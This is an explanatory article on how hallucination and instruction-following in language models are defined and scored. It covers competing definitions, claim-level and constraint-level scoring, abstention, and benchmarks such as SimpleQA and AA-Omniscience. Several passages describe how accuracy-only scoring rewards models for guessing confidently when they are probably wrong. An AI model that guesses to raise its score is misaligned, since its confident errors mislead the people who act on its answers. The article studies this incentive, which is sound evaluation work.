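# Measuring Hallucination and Instruction-Following in Language Model Output

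## What is being scored: text, claims and instructions

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to respond usefully to requests. The user supplies a prompt, which may include a question, a list of instructions or a document to work from, and the model generates a response. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way.

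The response can go wrong in two ways. It can present something untrue or unsupported as fact. This is usually called hallucination, although Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, found no single agreed definition in the field. The response can also fail to follow the user's instructions, for instance by exceeding a word limit or leaving out a required topic.

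Text prediction alone explains much of why language models hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares spelling with a pet's birthday. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so a large enough model stops making spelling mistakes, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. In its simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Later training reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it.

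People act on what language models write. Norman and colleagues describe chatbots that gave voters the wrong date for early voting, and lawyers whom a court disciplined in 2025 because their filings cited invented cases. Evaluation scores also influence decisions about the models themselves. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers in effect optimise for the scores throughout a model's development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Buyers use the scores too, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions procurement among the decisions that evaluations inform. Errors in scoring can therefore lead to flaws in the models that people use.

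### One request, three replies

Suppose a user writes, "In exactly two sentences, tell me which city is the capital of Australia and when Parliament moved there." Here are three possible replies.

- "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Parliament moved there from Melbourne in 1927."
- "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Parliament moved there from Melbourne in 1936."
- "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Parliament used to sit in Melbourne. It moved to Canberra in 1927."

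The first reply is true and has the right length. The 1936 reply keeps to two sentences but gets the date wrong, so a test of length alone would pass it. The last reply contains no error but runs to three sentences, so it would pass a test of facts alone.

The two failures can overlap, even in this example. The user asked when Parliament moved, so a reply with the wrong year arguably also fails to meet that part of the request. The test designer has to decide beforehand whether the requirement is "gives a date" or "gives the right date", because under the second reading a wrong year counts as both a factual error and a failure to follow instructions.

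Some tests require both kinds of success at once. In *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026), a response succeeds only if it takes the correct next step, follows the applicable policy and contains no unsupported factual claim. The researchers score helpfulness and naturalness separately. The test has only 30 examples. A combined score suits someone who needs the whole response to be usable, but the score alone doesn't show which condition failed.

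### The five parts of a measurement

Every measurement of hallucination or instruction-following has a set of prompts, a unit, a reference, a checker and a rule that turns the checker's verdicts into a score. Two tests can share a name such as "hallucination rate" and differ in all five.

The prompts usually come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with a scoring method. The wording of the prompts and the model's settings also affect the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats those choices as part of the test protocol. A model's score on a few hundred fixed questions is also distinct from its score on all questions of that type, which an evaluator can only estimate. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied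 a family of statistical models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and in many cases could state a score's uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

Badly written prompts cause a different problem, especially for instruction-following. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the automatic tests look in one particular place, a model can do everything the task asked and still fail.

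The unit is what gets scored: a whole answer, a single claim, or a single constraint (one checkable requirement within an instruction). The reply with the wrong year scores 0 as a whole answer because it contains an error. Scored by claim, it gets 75%, because three of its four claims are true: Canberra is the capital, Parliament moved there, and it moved from Melbourne. The fourth claim, that the move happened in 1936, is false. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of how stored information about a user affects a model's reasoning, applies the same kind of splitting to instructions. Its grader counts the explicit instructions in the question and how many of them the answer satisfies. An instruction that is only partly satisfied counts as not followed.

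The reference is what the checker compares the unit with. For factuality, which is agreement with the real world, the reference is in practice often a stored answer. Anthropic's *Empirical performance evaluations* calls this a "golden answer", which can be either a text that the output must match exactly or an example of a perfect answer for the grader to compare it with. For faithfulness, the reference is a document or data in the prompt. These two references can disagree. If the user pastes in an article that misprints the date as 1936, a reply that gives 1936 is faithful to the article but false about Australia. For instruction-following, the reference is the request itself, and the difficulty is working out what the request requires.

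The checker may be a program, a person or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. A program can count sentences quickly, cheaply and identically every time, but it is much worse at judging meaning. For example, a search for the string "1927" would reject a reply that dates the move to two years before the Wall Street crash of 1929. A model judge can usually recognise that both refer to the same year, but its verdicts may change from one run to the next. Anthropic recommends calibrating it against human graders, who are the most trusted of the three but also the slowest and most expensive.

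*DRIFTLENS* shows how much the judge matters. It used the open model GPT-OSS-120B as its judge and found enough variance between evaluation runs to recommend repeated measurements. It also excluded every example on which the judge expressed uncertainty, so its scores describe only the cases that the judge found clear. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* used one model in two grading roles and arbitrated the disagreements, but it acknowledges that the two roles are not two independent judges. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can shift a test towards what a machine can easily score and away from what the evaluator wanted to know.

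The last component is the rule that combines the checks into a score. Suppose two responses each face four instructions, and one response satisfies all four while the other satisfies three. A loose score is the share of instructions satisfied, here seven of eight (87.5%), while a strict score is the share of responses that satisfy all their instructions, here one of two (50%). *DRIFTLENS* reports both scores. Other rules give some checks more weight or require a total above some threshold.

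A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators must also choose how to score repeated attempts. Anthropic gives the example of a model that succeeds on 75% of attempts, for which the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is about 98%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. A developer could truthfully report any of the three percentages.

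### Precision, recall and abstention

When the unit is a claim, an output can be scored on factual precision and factual recall, and raising one score tends to lower the other. Factual precision is the share of the output's claims that are supported. Factual recall is the share of required facts that the output includes. To compute recall, someone must first list the required facts.

Imagine a request for a short biography, and a list of ten facts that a good answer would include.

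| Response | Claims made | Supported claims | Listed facts included | Factual precision | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 8 | 6 | 5 of 10 | 75% | 50% |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 2 of 10 | 100% | 20% |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 | undefined | 0% |

The long response has six supported claims but only five listed facts, because one of its true claims is not on the list. Its hallucination rate is 25%, or two of its eight claims. The short response contains no errors but omits information most readers would want. Which response is better depends on the use. The international guidance gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer who is afraid of missing strong candidates cares about recall, while one who mainly wants to keep out unqualified candidates cares about precision.

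The last row is an abstention, a response that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. Its precision is undefined because there are no claims to divide by, so an evaluator who averages precision over many responses must decide how to handle abstentions.

On short questions, where each answer is simply right, wrong or withheld, two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates if one abstains more often. OpenAI published figures in September 2025 for two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. O4-mini ranks two points higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The size of the gap in error rates also depends on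 the denominator. As a share of attempted questions, wrong answers come to about 76% for o4-mini and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a much narrower gap than 75% against 26% of all questions.

### What a sentence says and what a speaker conveys

The standard test of whether a document supports a claim is entailment. One text entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927" entails "Parliament moved to Canberra in the 1920s", but the second sentence does not entail the first, because the move could have happened in another year of that decade. If a source gives only the decade, a response that gives the year has added a detail that the source does not support.

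In an example from Marcu's *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* (1994), most people who hear "Jane has three exams this term" will believe "Jane has only three exams this term". The first sentence does not entail the second, because the speaker can add "in fact, she has four" without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains why this is a practical test: a speaker can cancel a conversational suggestion by adding a few words, but trying to cancel an entailment produces a contradiction. For example, it would be contradictory to say that Parliament moved in 1927 but did not move in the 1920s.

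In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) built an account of conversation on this difference. He tied what a speaker says closely to the conventional meaning of the words, but what the speaker conveys can go well beyond that meaning. Suppose a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by remarks that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by says only where the garage is, but also conveys that it is open, or may be, and has petrol to sell, because otherwise there would be little point in mentioning it. Grice called content conveyed in this way, without being stated, implicature.

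The driver can work this out by assuming that the passer-by is cooperating. Grice described cooperation in talk through four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which means saying nothing you believe to be false and nothing for which you lack adequate evidence.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

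Quality is the maxim closest to hallucination, and it is stricter than most factual tests because it requires adequate evidence as well as truth. A model that guesses a birthday correctly violates Grice's maxim but still earns a point on an accuracy benchmark. The maxims can also conflict. In one of Grice's examples, a traveller asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less informative than the traveller needs because the speaker does not know the town and will not make one up. A scoring rule that accepts only the name of the town would give this answer a zero, the same score as a wrong town.

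*Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the four maxims for conversations between people and chatbots and adds two more. One addition, transparency, requires among other things that a response make clear the limits of the speaker's knowledge. The paper also divides Quality into truthfulness, which is agreement between a response and the facts, and honesty, which is agreement between a response and what the speaker believes. An evaluator can check truthfulness by comparing responses with a reference. Checking honesty generally requires access to the model's internal state, or at least an estimate of it, and researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all.

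## Definitions of hallucination

Definitions of hallucination differ mainly in what they compare a text with. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of published usage, lists two 2023 papers on climate change that define the word differently. One counts any output that is semantically incorrect or that the input text does not support. Under the other, the only tests are whether a particular report adequately supports the answer and whether the model cites its references honestly. If a model repeats an error from the report and cites it honestly, the answer is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

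### Text without support in a source

The term "hallucination" came to computing through computer vision, where it described something useful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to programs that sharpen an image by inventing plausible detail. In translation, it came to mean a fault. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material", and translation researchers have largely kept this narrow sense. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) places hallucinations at the extreme end of translation faults and distinguishes those triggered by a small change to the input, such as a misspelling, from those that occur on unaltered text.

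*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) uses a broader definition for summaries, counting a summary as hallucinated if the document does not support every part of it. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in it. One test article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which was intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office. Another summary gave Goldsmith's first name as Nigel, which was extrinsic. The year 2016 was also extrinsic because the article never mentions it, although it was correct.

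Maynez and colleagues called true but unsupported additions factual hallucinations, and considered them acceptable when background knowledge improves a summary. Three trained annotators read each one-sentence summary of 500 BBC articles. Journalists wrote some of the summaries and four systems generated the rest. The annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Factual hallucinations were rare, as over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The systems are now obsolete, but researchers still use the intrinsic and extrinsic categories.

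The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination has changed, however. Ji and colleagues call an output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If an article says that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. Under these definitions, the two London examples switch categories. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic because the article calls him Zac, and "former London mayor" becomes extrinsic because the article does not say whether Khan had held the office. Two evaluators who report rates of intrinsic hallucination may therefore be counting different errors.

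Ji and colleagues treat faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. They note that some researchers take the source as the standard of fact, which makes faithfulness and factuality interchangeable. They also found that tolerance for hallucination depends on the task. Researchers accept very little in summaries but somewhat more in open conversation, where a system should also be engaging.

### Chatbots and the missing source

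Questions to chatbots often come without a source document, so many researchers judge the answers against real-world facts instead. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) observes that recent work on large language models used "hallucination" only for false statements and unverifiable fabrications, so a correct addition such as "2016" no longer counted. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) keeps both standards. It distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucination, which covers conflicts with the supplied context, logical inconsistency and neglected instructions. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes the interchangeable use of "hallucination" and "factuality".

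Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, separated them again. Factuality, they argue, needs an authority outside the model, and people may dispute what that authority says. Hallucination concerns only the information that the model had access to. An output is an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input. It is an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input can neither support nor refute it. Their examples show how far this departs from a test of truth:

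- A model whose training data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the Paris Games of 2024 this is false, but it matches the training data, so it is a factual error and not a hallucination.
- A document in the prompt says that the 2024 Games took place on Mars. The user asks where the document puts them, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true of the world and is an intrinsic hallucination.
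- A user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model praises its collection of novels. This is an extrinsic hallucination.

The new definition also reverses an earlier classification. Ji and colleagues counted it as hallucination when a model reproduced private details from its training data, because the prompt did not contain them. Bang and colleagues do not, because they exclude any text that some part of the training data supports. By their definition, a popular myth that a model learned from the web is not a hallucination either, so the definition is a poor guide to whether a reader should believe an answer. It is more useful to a developer, because hallucinations and outdated facts have different remedies. Declining to answer avoids a hallucination but adds nothing to the model's knowledge, whereas supplying current documents can correct an outdated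 fact.

The definition is also hard to apply directly, because an evaluator can seldom search everything a model was trained on. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Their three tasks consist of short questions about Wikipedia articles, questions about the articles that need long answers, and questions about invented things, which no training data should describe. A computer generates new questions for each evaluation so that models cannot memorise them. A response that repeats an error from another website in the training data would fail the test, even though the definition does not count it as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopted the distinction and used all three tasks, along with a set of document-based answers in which people had marked the hallucinated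 passages.

### Entailment between input and output

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, begins with a simpler task, in which a program turns structured data into a sentence. His main example has three data items about a place x: it is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its price is low. A perfect sentence would convey all three and nothing else. He therefore checks whether the input entails the output and whether the output entails the input. If neither does, he also checks whether they contradict each other. The table applies his five classes to this example and a second one, in which the data give a temperature above 22°C. The symbol ⊨ means "entails".

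| Class | Relation | Restaurant | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | input ⊨ output, output ⊨ input | "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" | "above 22" |
| Too weak | only input ⊨ output | "x is an Italian restaurant" | "above 21" |
| Too strong | only output ⊨ input | "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | "above 23" |
| Independent | neither, and both could be true | "x is a veggie restaurant" | "below 25" |
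| Contradictory | neither, and both cannot be true | "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | "below 22" |

Two further classes cover sentences that are defective regardless of the data, either because they are always true, such as "x is Italian or not", or because they contradict themselves, such as "x is a veggie steak restaurant".

Earlier schemes merged some of these classes. Dušek and Kasner (2020) called an output a hallucination if it did not follow from the input, and an omission if the input did not follow from it. Under these definitions, the veggie restaurant and the Norwegian restaurant are each both a hallucination and an omission, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the data. Ji and colleagues separate these two, but they group the affordable veggie Italian restaurant with the plain veggie restaurant because the data neither support nor contradict either description,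 even though the first keeps all the original information and the second loses most of it. They also have no label for omissions, so "x is an Italian restaurant" gets no label. Thomson and Reiter sort errors by the kind of word that is wrong, and van Deemter expects that all four faulty temperatures would count as incorrect numbers under their scheme.

Van Deemter acknowledges that entailment shows whether a text has added or lost information, but not how much. "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same class as the veggie restaurant example because both are independent of the data. Entailment is also hard to judge when words are vague. For example, it is unclear whether "above 22°C" entails "It's a warm day".

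The scheme applies in full only when the task is to express everything in the input. A summary should follow from its document but need not include everything in it. For an open-ended question or an essay, it is hard to say what the input is. The prompt contains little of the answer. If the training data were the input, every possible output would count as supported, because the data contain contradictions and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Van Deemter notes that treating the training data as the input would require a different logic. He suggests replacing the two entailment checks by asking whether the output is objectively true and whether it is informative enough for its purpose. He doubts that anyone can always answer these questions objectively for something like a political essay. Even a true text may lead its reader to a false conclusion by telling only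 part of the truth.

### A reference world for each test

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, propose one definition with adjustable parts. An evaluator specifies four things:

- The reference world, W = (S, H, R), fixes what is true. S is the set of possible states of affairs, H the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier messages, and R the rules that say which combinations are allowed. It can be anything from a single document to a database or a chess program.
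- The view function, V, selects the part of that world that the model can see for a given input x.
- The conflict policy, P, says which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function, T, labels each claim c in the output as true, false or unknown, given W and P.

An output y is a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y), the set of claims in y. The evaluator chooses how to extract the claims.

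Their opening example shows why the choice of reference world and conflict policy matters. A prompt contains the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. If the passage is the reference world and overrides outside knowledge, the claim that Holmes is fictional is unknown, because the passage does not address it, but the claim that he has no address is false. That one false claim is enough to make the reply a hallucination. If the reference world is the real one and its facts override the passage, both claims are true and the reply is not a hallucination. The reply "221B Baker Street" would get the opposite verdicts, at least if it is read as a claim about a real resident.

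The view function matters because a model may have to answer without access to the relevant facts. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model given no documents answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. None of the reference world is in the model's view, but the claim is still false in that world. Liu and colleagues also separate hallucination from other failures of agents, which are models that act through tools. An agent hallucinates if it tries to click a "Submit" button that doesn't exist, but if it correctly identifies the available buttons and chooses the wrong one, it has made a planning error.

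The definition is narrower than its title suggests. Older definitions of extrinsic hallucination include claims that the source can't confirm, but this one classes such claims as unknown, not as hallucinations. An evaluator could recover the older category by adding a rule that whatever the document omits is false, but then the correct year, 2016, would also be labelled false. Hedged statements such as "X is likely true" fall outside the definition unless they give a checkable probability. Liu and colleagues accept that no complete reference world exists for open questions, and recommend a bounded and dated substitute, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. The main benefit of the definition is that evaluators have to state these choices.

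Games and simulations avoid the problem, since a program can hold the whole reference world. The benchmark *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) has questions about three such worlds: 839 about small grid-shaped environments, 350 about chess positions and 529 about the record of a computer session. A program grades the answers without a model judge, and the hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on did best in all three, with rates of 5.0% on the grids, 0.3% on chess and 5.9% on the computer sessions. With reasoning off, its rate on chess was 48.3%.

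*HalluWorld* also varies the conflict policy. In some grids, a notice contradicts what the model can observe, and the policy is to trust the observation. Even accurate notices could mislead. On one level, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 42.0% of questions wrongly with an accurate notice and 28.4% without it. When the evidence could not settle a question about a computer session, GPT-5.5 failed to answer "cannot determine" 23.1% of the time. The benchmark counts these failures as hallucinations, although the formal definition exempts claims whose truth is unknown. It also counts a miscalculated chess position the same way as an invented file, so its rates measure reasoning and memory as much as fabrication.

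### Hallucination as confident error

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means that the response does not explicitly express uncertainty. The previous definitions do not include this condition. The paper adds it because a phrase like "I'm not sure" gives the reader a cue to check the answer, which a flat assertion does not.

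One team audited 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted unfaithful output and 4% counted inconsistency within a response. The team also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

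Kim and colleagues then divide errors by whether the model can produce the right answer at all. They take a question that the model gets wrong and ask it again under other conditions: with different wording, with different instructions and with different settings for the randomness of the output. None of the changes adds a hint. The results determine the label:

- Semantic illusion: the model answers correctly under at least one condition.
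- Expressed uncertainty: it never answers correctly, but admits uncertainty under at least one condition.
- Confabulation: it answers wrongly under every condition and never admits uncertainty.

Hallucinations include semantic illusions and confabulations, but not expressed uncertainty. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, for example, people readily answer "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's.

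These labels apply to questions, and they don't always fit the definition of a hallucination as a confident error. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers a rewording correctly, the formal rule labels the question a semantic illusion, even though the original reply asserted nothing false. Conversely, if the model's original answer is flatly wrong, but it admits doubt under even one other condition and never answers correctly, the rule labels the question expressed uncertainty. An evaluator who wants to know what users saw has to score the original response separately.

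Kim and colleagues recommend using about ten rewordings, with randomness switched off or set low. In tests that sampled from a pool of 30 rewordings, ten were enough to reach a kappa of about 0.8 with the full set of labels (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). They also ask evaluators to publish a curve showing how the labels settle as the number of rewordings increases.

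The resulting share of confabulations is only an upper bound on the share of questions that a model cannot answer correctly under any rewording. If ten rewordings failed but an eleventh succeeded, the confabulation would become a semantic illusion, and no later failures could reverse that label. Among the questions labelled semantic illusions, the Llama model answered the median question correctly on only 13% of the rewordings. If attempts were independent, ten rewordings of such a question would all fail with probability 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, and the question would be labelled a confabulation. Lucky guesses lower the measured share. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will almost certainly be right at least once in ten attempts, so one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge.

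Instructions affect the share of confabulations even more. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%.

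They used these labels to re-test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty. With the answer-only instructions, these seven gave responses that expressed uncertainty the highest average hallucination score, 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A detector could therefore look successful mainly by flagging responses in which the model had already admitted doubt. With the added instruction, the seven missed about half of the few remaining confabulations, though results varied widely between methods. With the answer-only instructions, uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. The distinction helps predict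 which correction methods will work, at least for two small models and questions with short answers.

### The dispute over the word

Some researchers would prefer another word. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model does not perceive anything when it answers a question. Several researchers favor "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive, although Kim and colleagues now use it for only one kind of error. They also cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) report in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that Hicks and colleagues object on philosophical grounds, arguing that the model is indifferent to truth. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too entrenched to replace. Müller and colleagues criticize the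 usual categories for classifying the text and ignoring its effect on the reader. A well-hedged error that a user discounts can get the same label as a bold one that the user acts on.

### One answer under each definition

This example uses the same article with the misprinted date, "Parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1936", but the user now asks when, according to the article, Parliament moved. The model replies, "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927." The reply is true but contradicts the article. The table extends each definition to this case, even those that researchers wrote for translations, summaries or questions asked without a document.

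| Definition | Label for "1927" |
|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Not a hallucination, because the reply is not detached from the article |
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination, because the article does not contain "1927"; also a factual hallucination, because the date is right |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic hallucination, because the reply contradicts the article |
| False or unverifiable content only, the usage common by 2023 | Not a hallucination |
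| *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* | Faithfulness hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Van Deemter | Contradictory |
| Liu and colleagues, article prevails | Hallucination |
| Liu and colleagues, real world prevails | Not a hallucination |
| Kim and colleagues, correct answer set as 1927 | Correct |
| Kim and colleagues, correct answer set as 1936 | Semantic illusion if any rewording produces "1936"; confabulation if none does and the model never admits uncertainty |

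## Short factual questions: scoring right, wrong and withheld answers

The simplest test of factuality uses questions with one short answer. A grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because each answer is a single claim, nobody has to split a text into separate claims or list the facts that a good answer should contain. The evaluator still has to choose the questions and decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with "I don't know".

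### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes how people wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and most had to be ones that at least one of OpenAI's models at the time failed to answer correctly. A second person answered each question without seeing the stored answer, and the team kept only questions where the two answers agreed. One question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

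The team still estimated that about 3% of the questions had faults. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas and colleagues (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates, correcting wrong answers, balancing the topics and revising the grader's instructions. Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because a model that answers correctly loses a point wherever the key is wrong.

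The grader is a model judge. It sees the question, the stored answer and the response, and chooses one of the three labels.

Wei and colleagues also proposed a score that takes abstention into account. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. For their 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and their results differed somewhat from those OpenAI published in September 2025. O4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini nevertheless has the higher F-score, about 23% compared with 21% for o4-mini.

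Even under the F-score, a model can gain by guessing when it is probably wrong. An extra attempt raises the score, on average, whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 23% therefore gains, on average, by answering any question it has at least a 12% chance of getting right.

### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis subtracts points for wrong answers in its test, AA-Omniscience. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

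A program built on GPT-5 wrote the AA-Omniscience questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the weak ones. For instance, it narrowed a question about remoteness of damage in contract law to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because many cases have addressed the subject. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer depended on one particular source. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was difficult. Error rates on AA-Omniscience, as on SimpleQA, therefore come from questions chosen to be hard, and a model's error rate on everyday questions may be much lower. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing could favour related models, and that all the questions are in English.

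The models get no documents and no search tool. Their instructions ask for the answer alone and add that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. A model judge then assigns one of four labels. In one example, the question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the stored answer is 24.8:

- Correct: "24.8".
- Partially correct: "25", which is accurate but not precise enough.
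- Incorrect: "28.0".
- Not attempted: the model says that it is not certain of the value.

The judge's instructions settle some borderline cases in debatable ways. In one example, a model asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, yet the response counts as not attempted. The instructions also require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but their examples accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. They also accept 100.2 million for a stored answer of 100 million, but treat 28.1 million for 28 million as only partially correct.

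Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions. Jackson and colleagues define two scores:

- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is positive when a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly, including those where it withholds an answer.

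When Artificial Analysis announced its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on this version. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has both the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67). The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. The remaining 9% or so are partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%. This figure is calculated from rounded scores, so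 the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

The table compares Fable 5.2 with three models from the first version. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49%* | 81% | −10* |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31%* | 48% | 4.8 |
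| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16% | 22%* | 26% | −6* |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12%* | 57%* | 67 |

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models at launch, but it gave more wrong answers than right ones. On a question set without the easiest questions, Fable 5.2 has more than twice Haiku's hallucination rate but roughly half Haiku's share of wrong answers.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 48 has a hallucination rate of 20%, because 12 of the 60 questions it didn't get right were answered wrongly. If it then learns the answers to 39 of the 48 it abstained on, it still gets 12 wrong, but its hallucination rate rises to 12 out of 21, or 57%.

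Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so the share of wrong answers among all questions cannot be higher. Carbon is therefore wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, and LFM3-1.7B on at most about 8%. Both give fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2.

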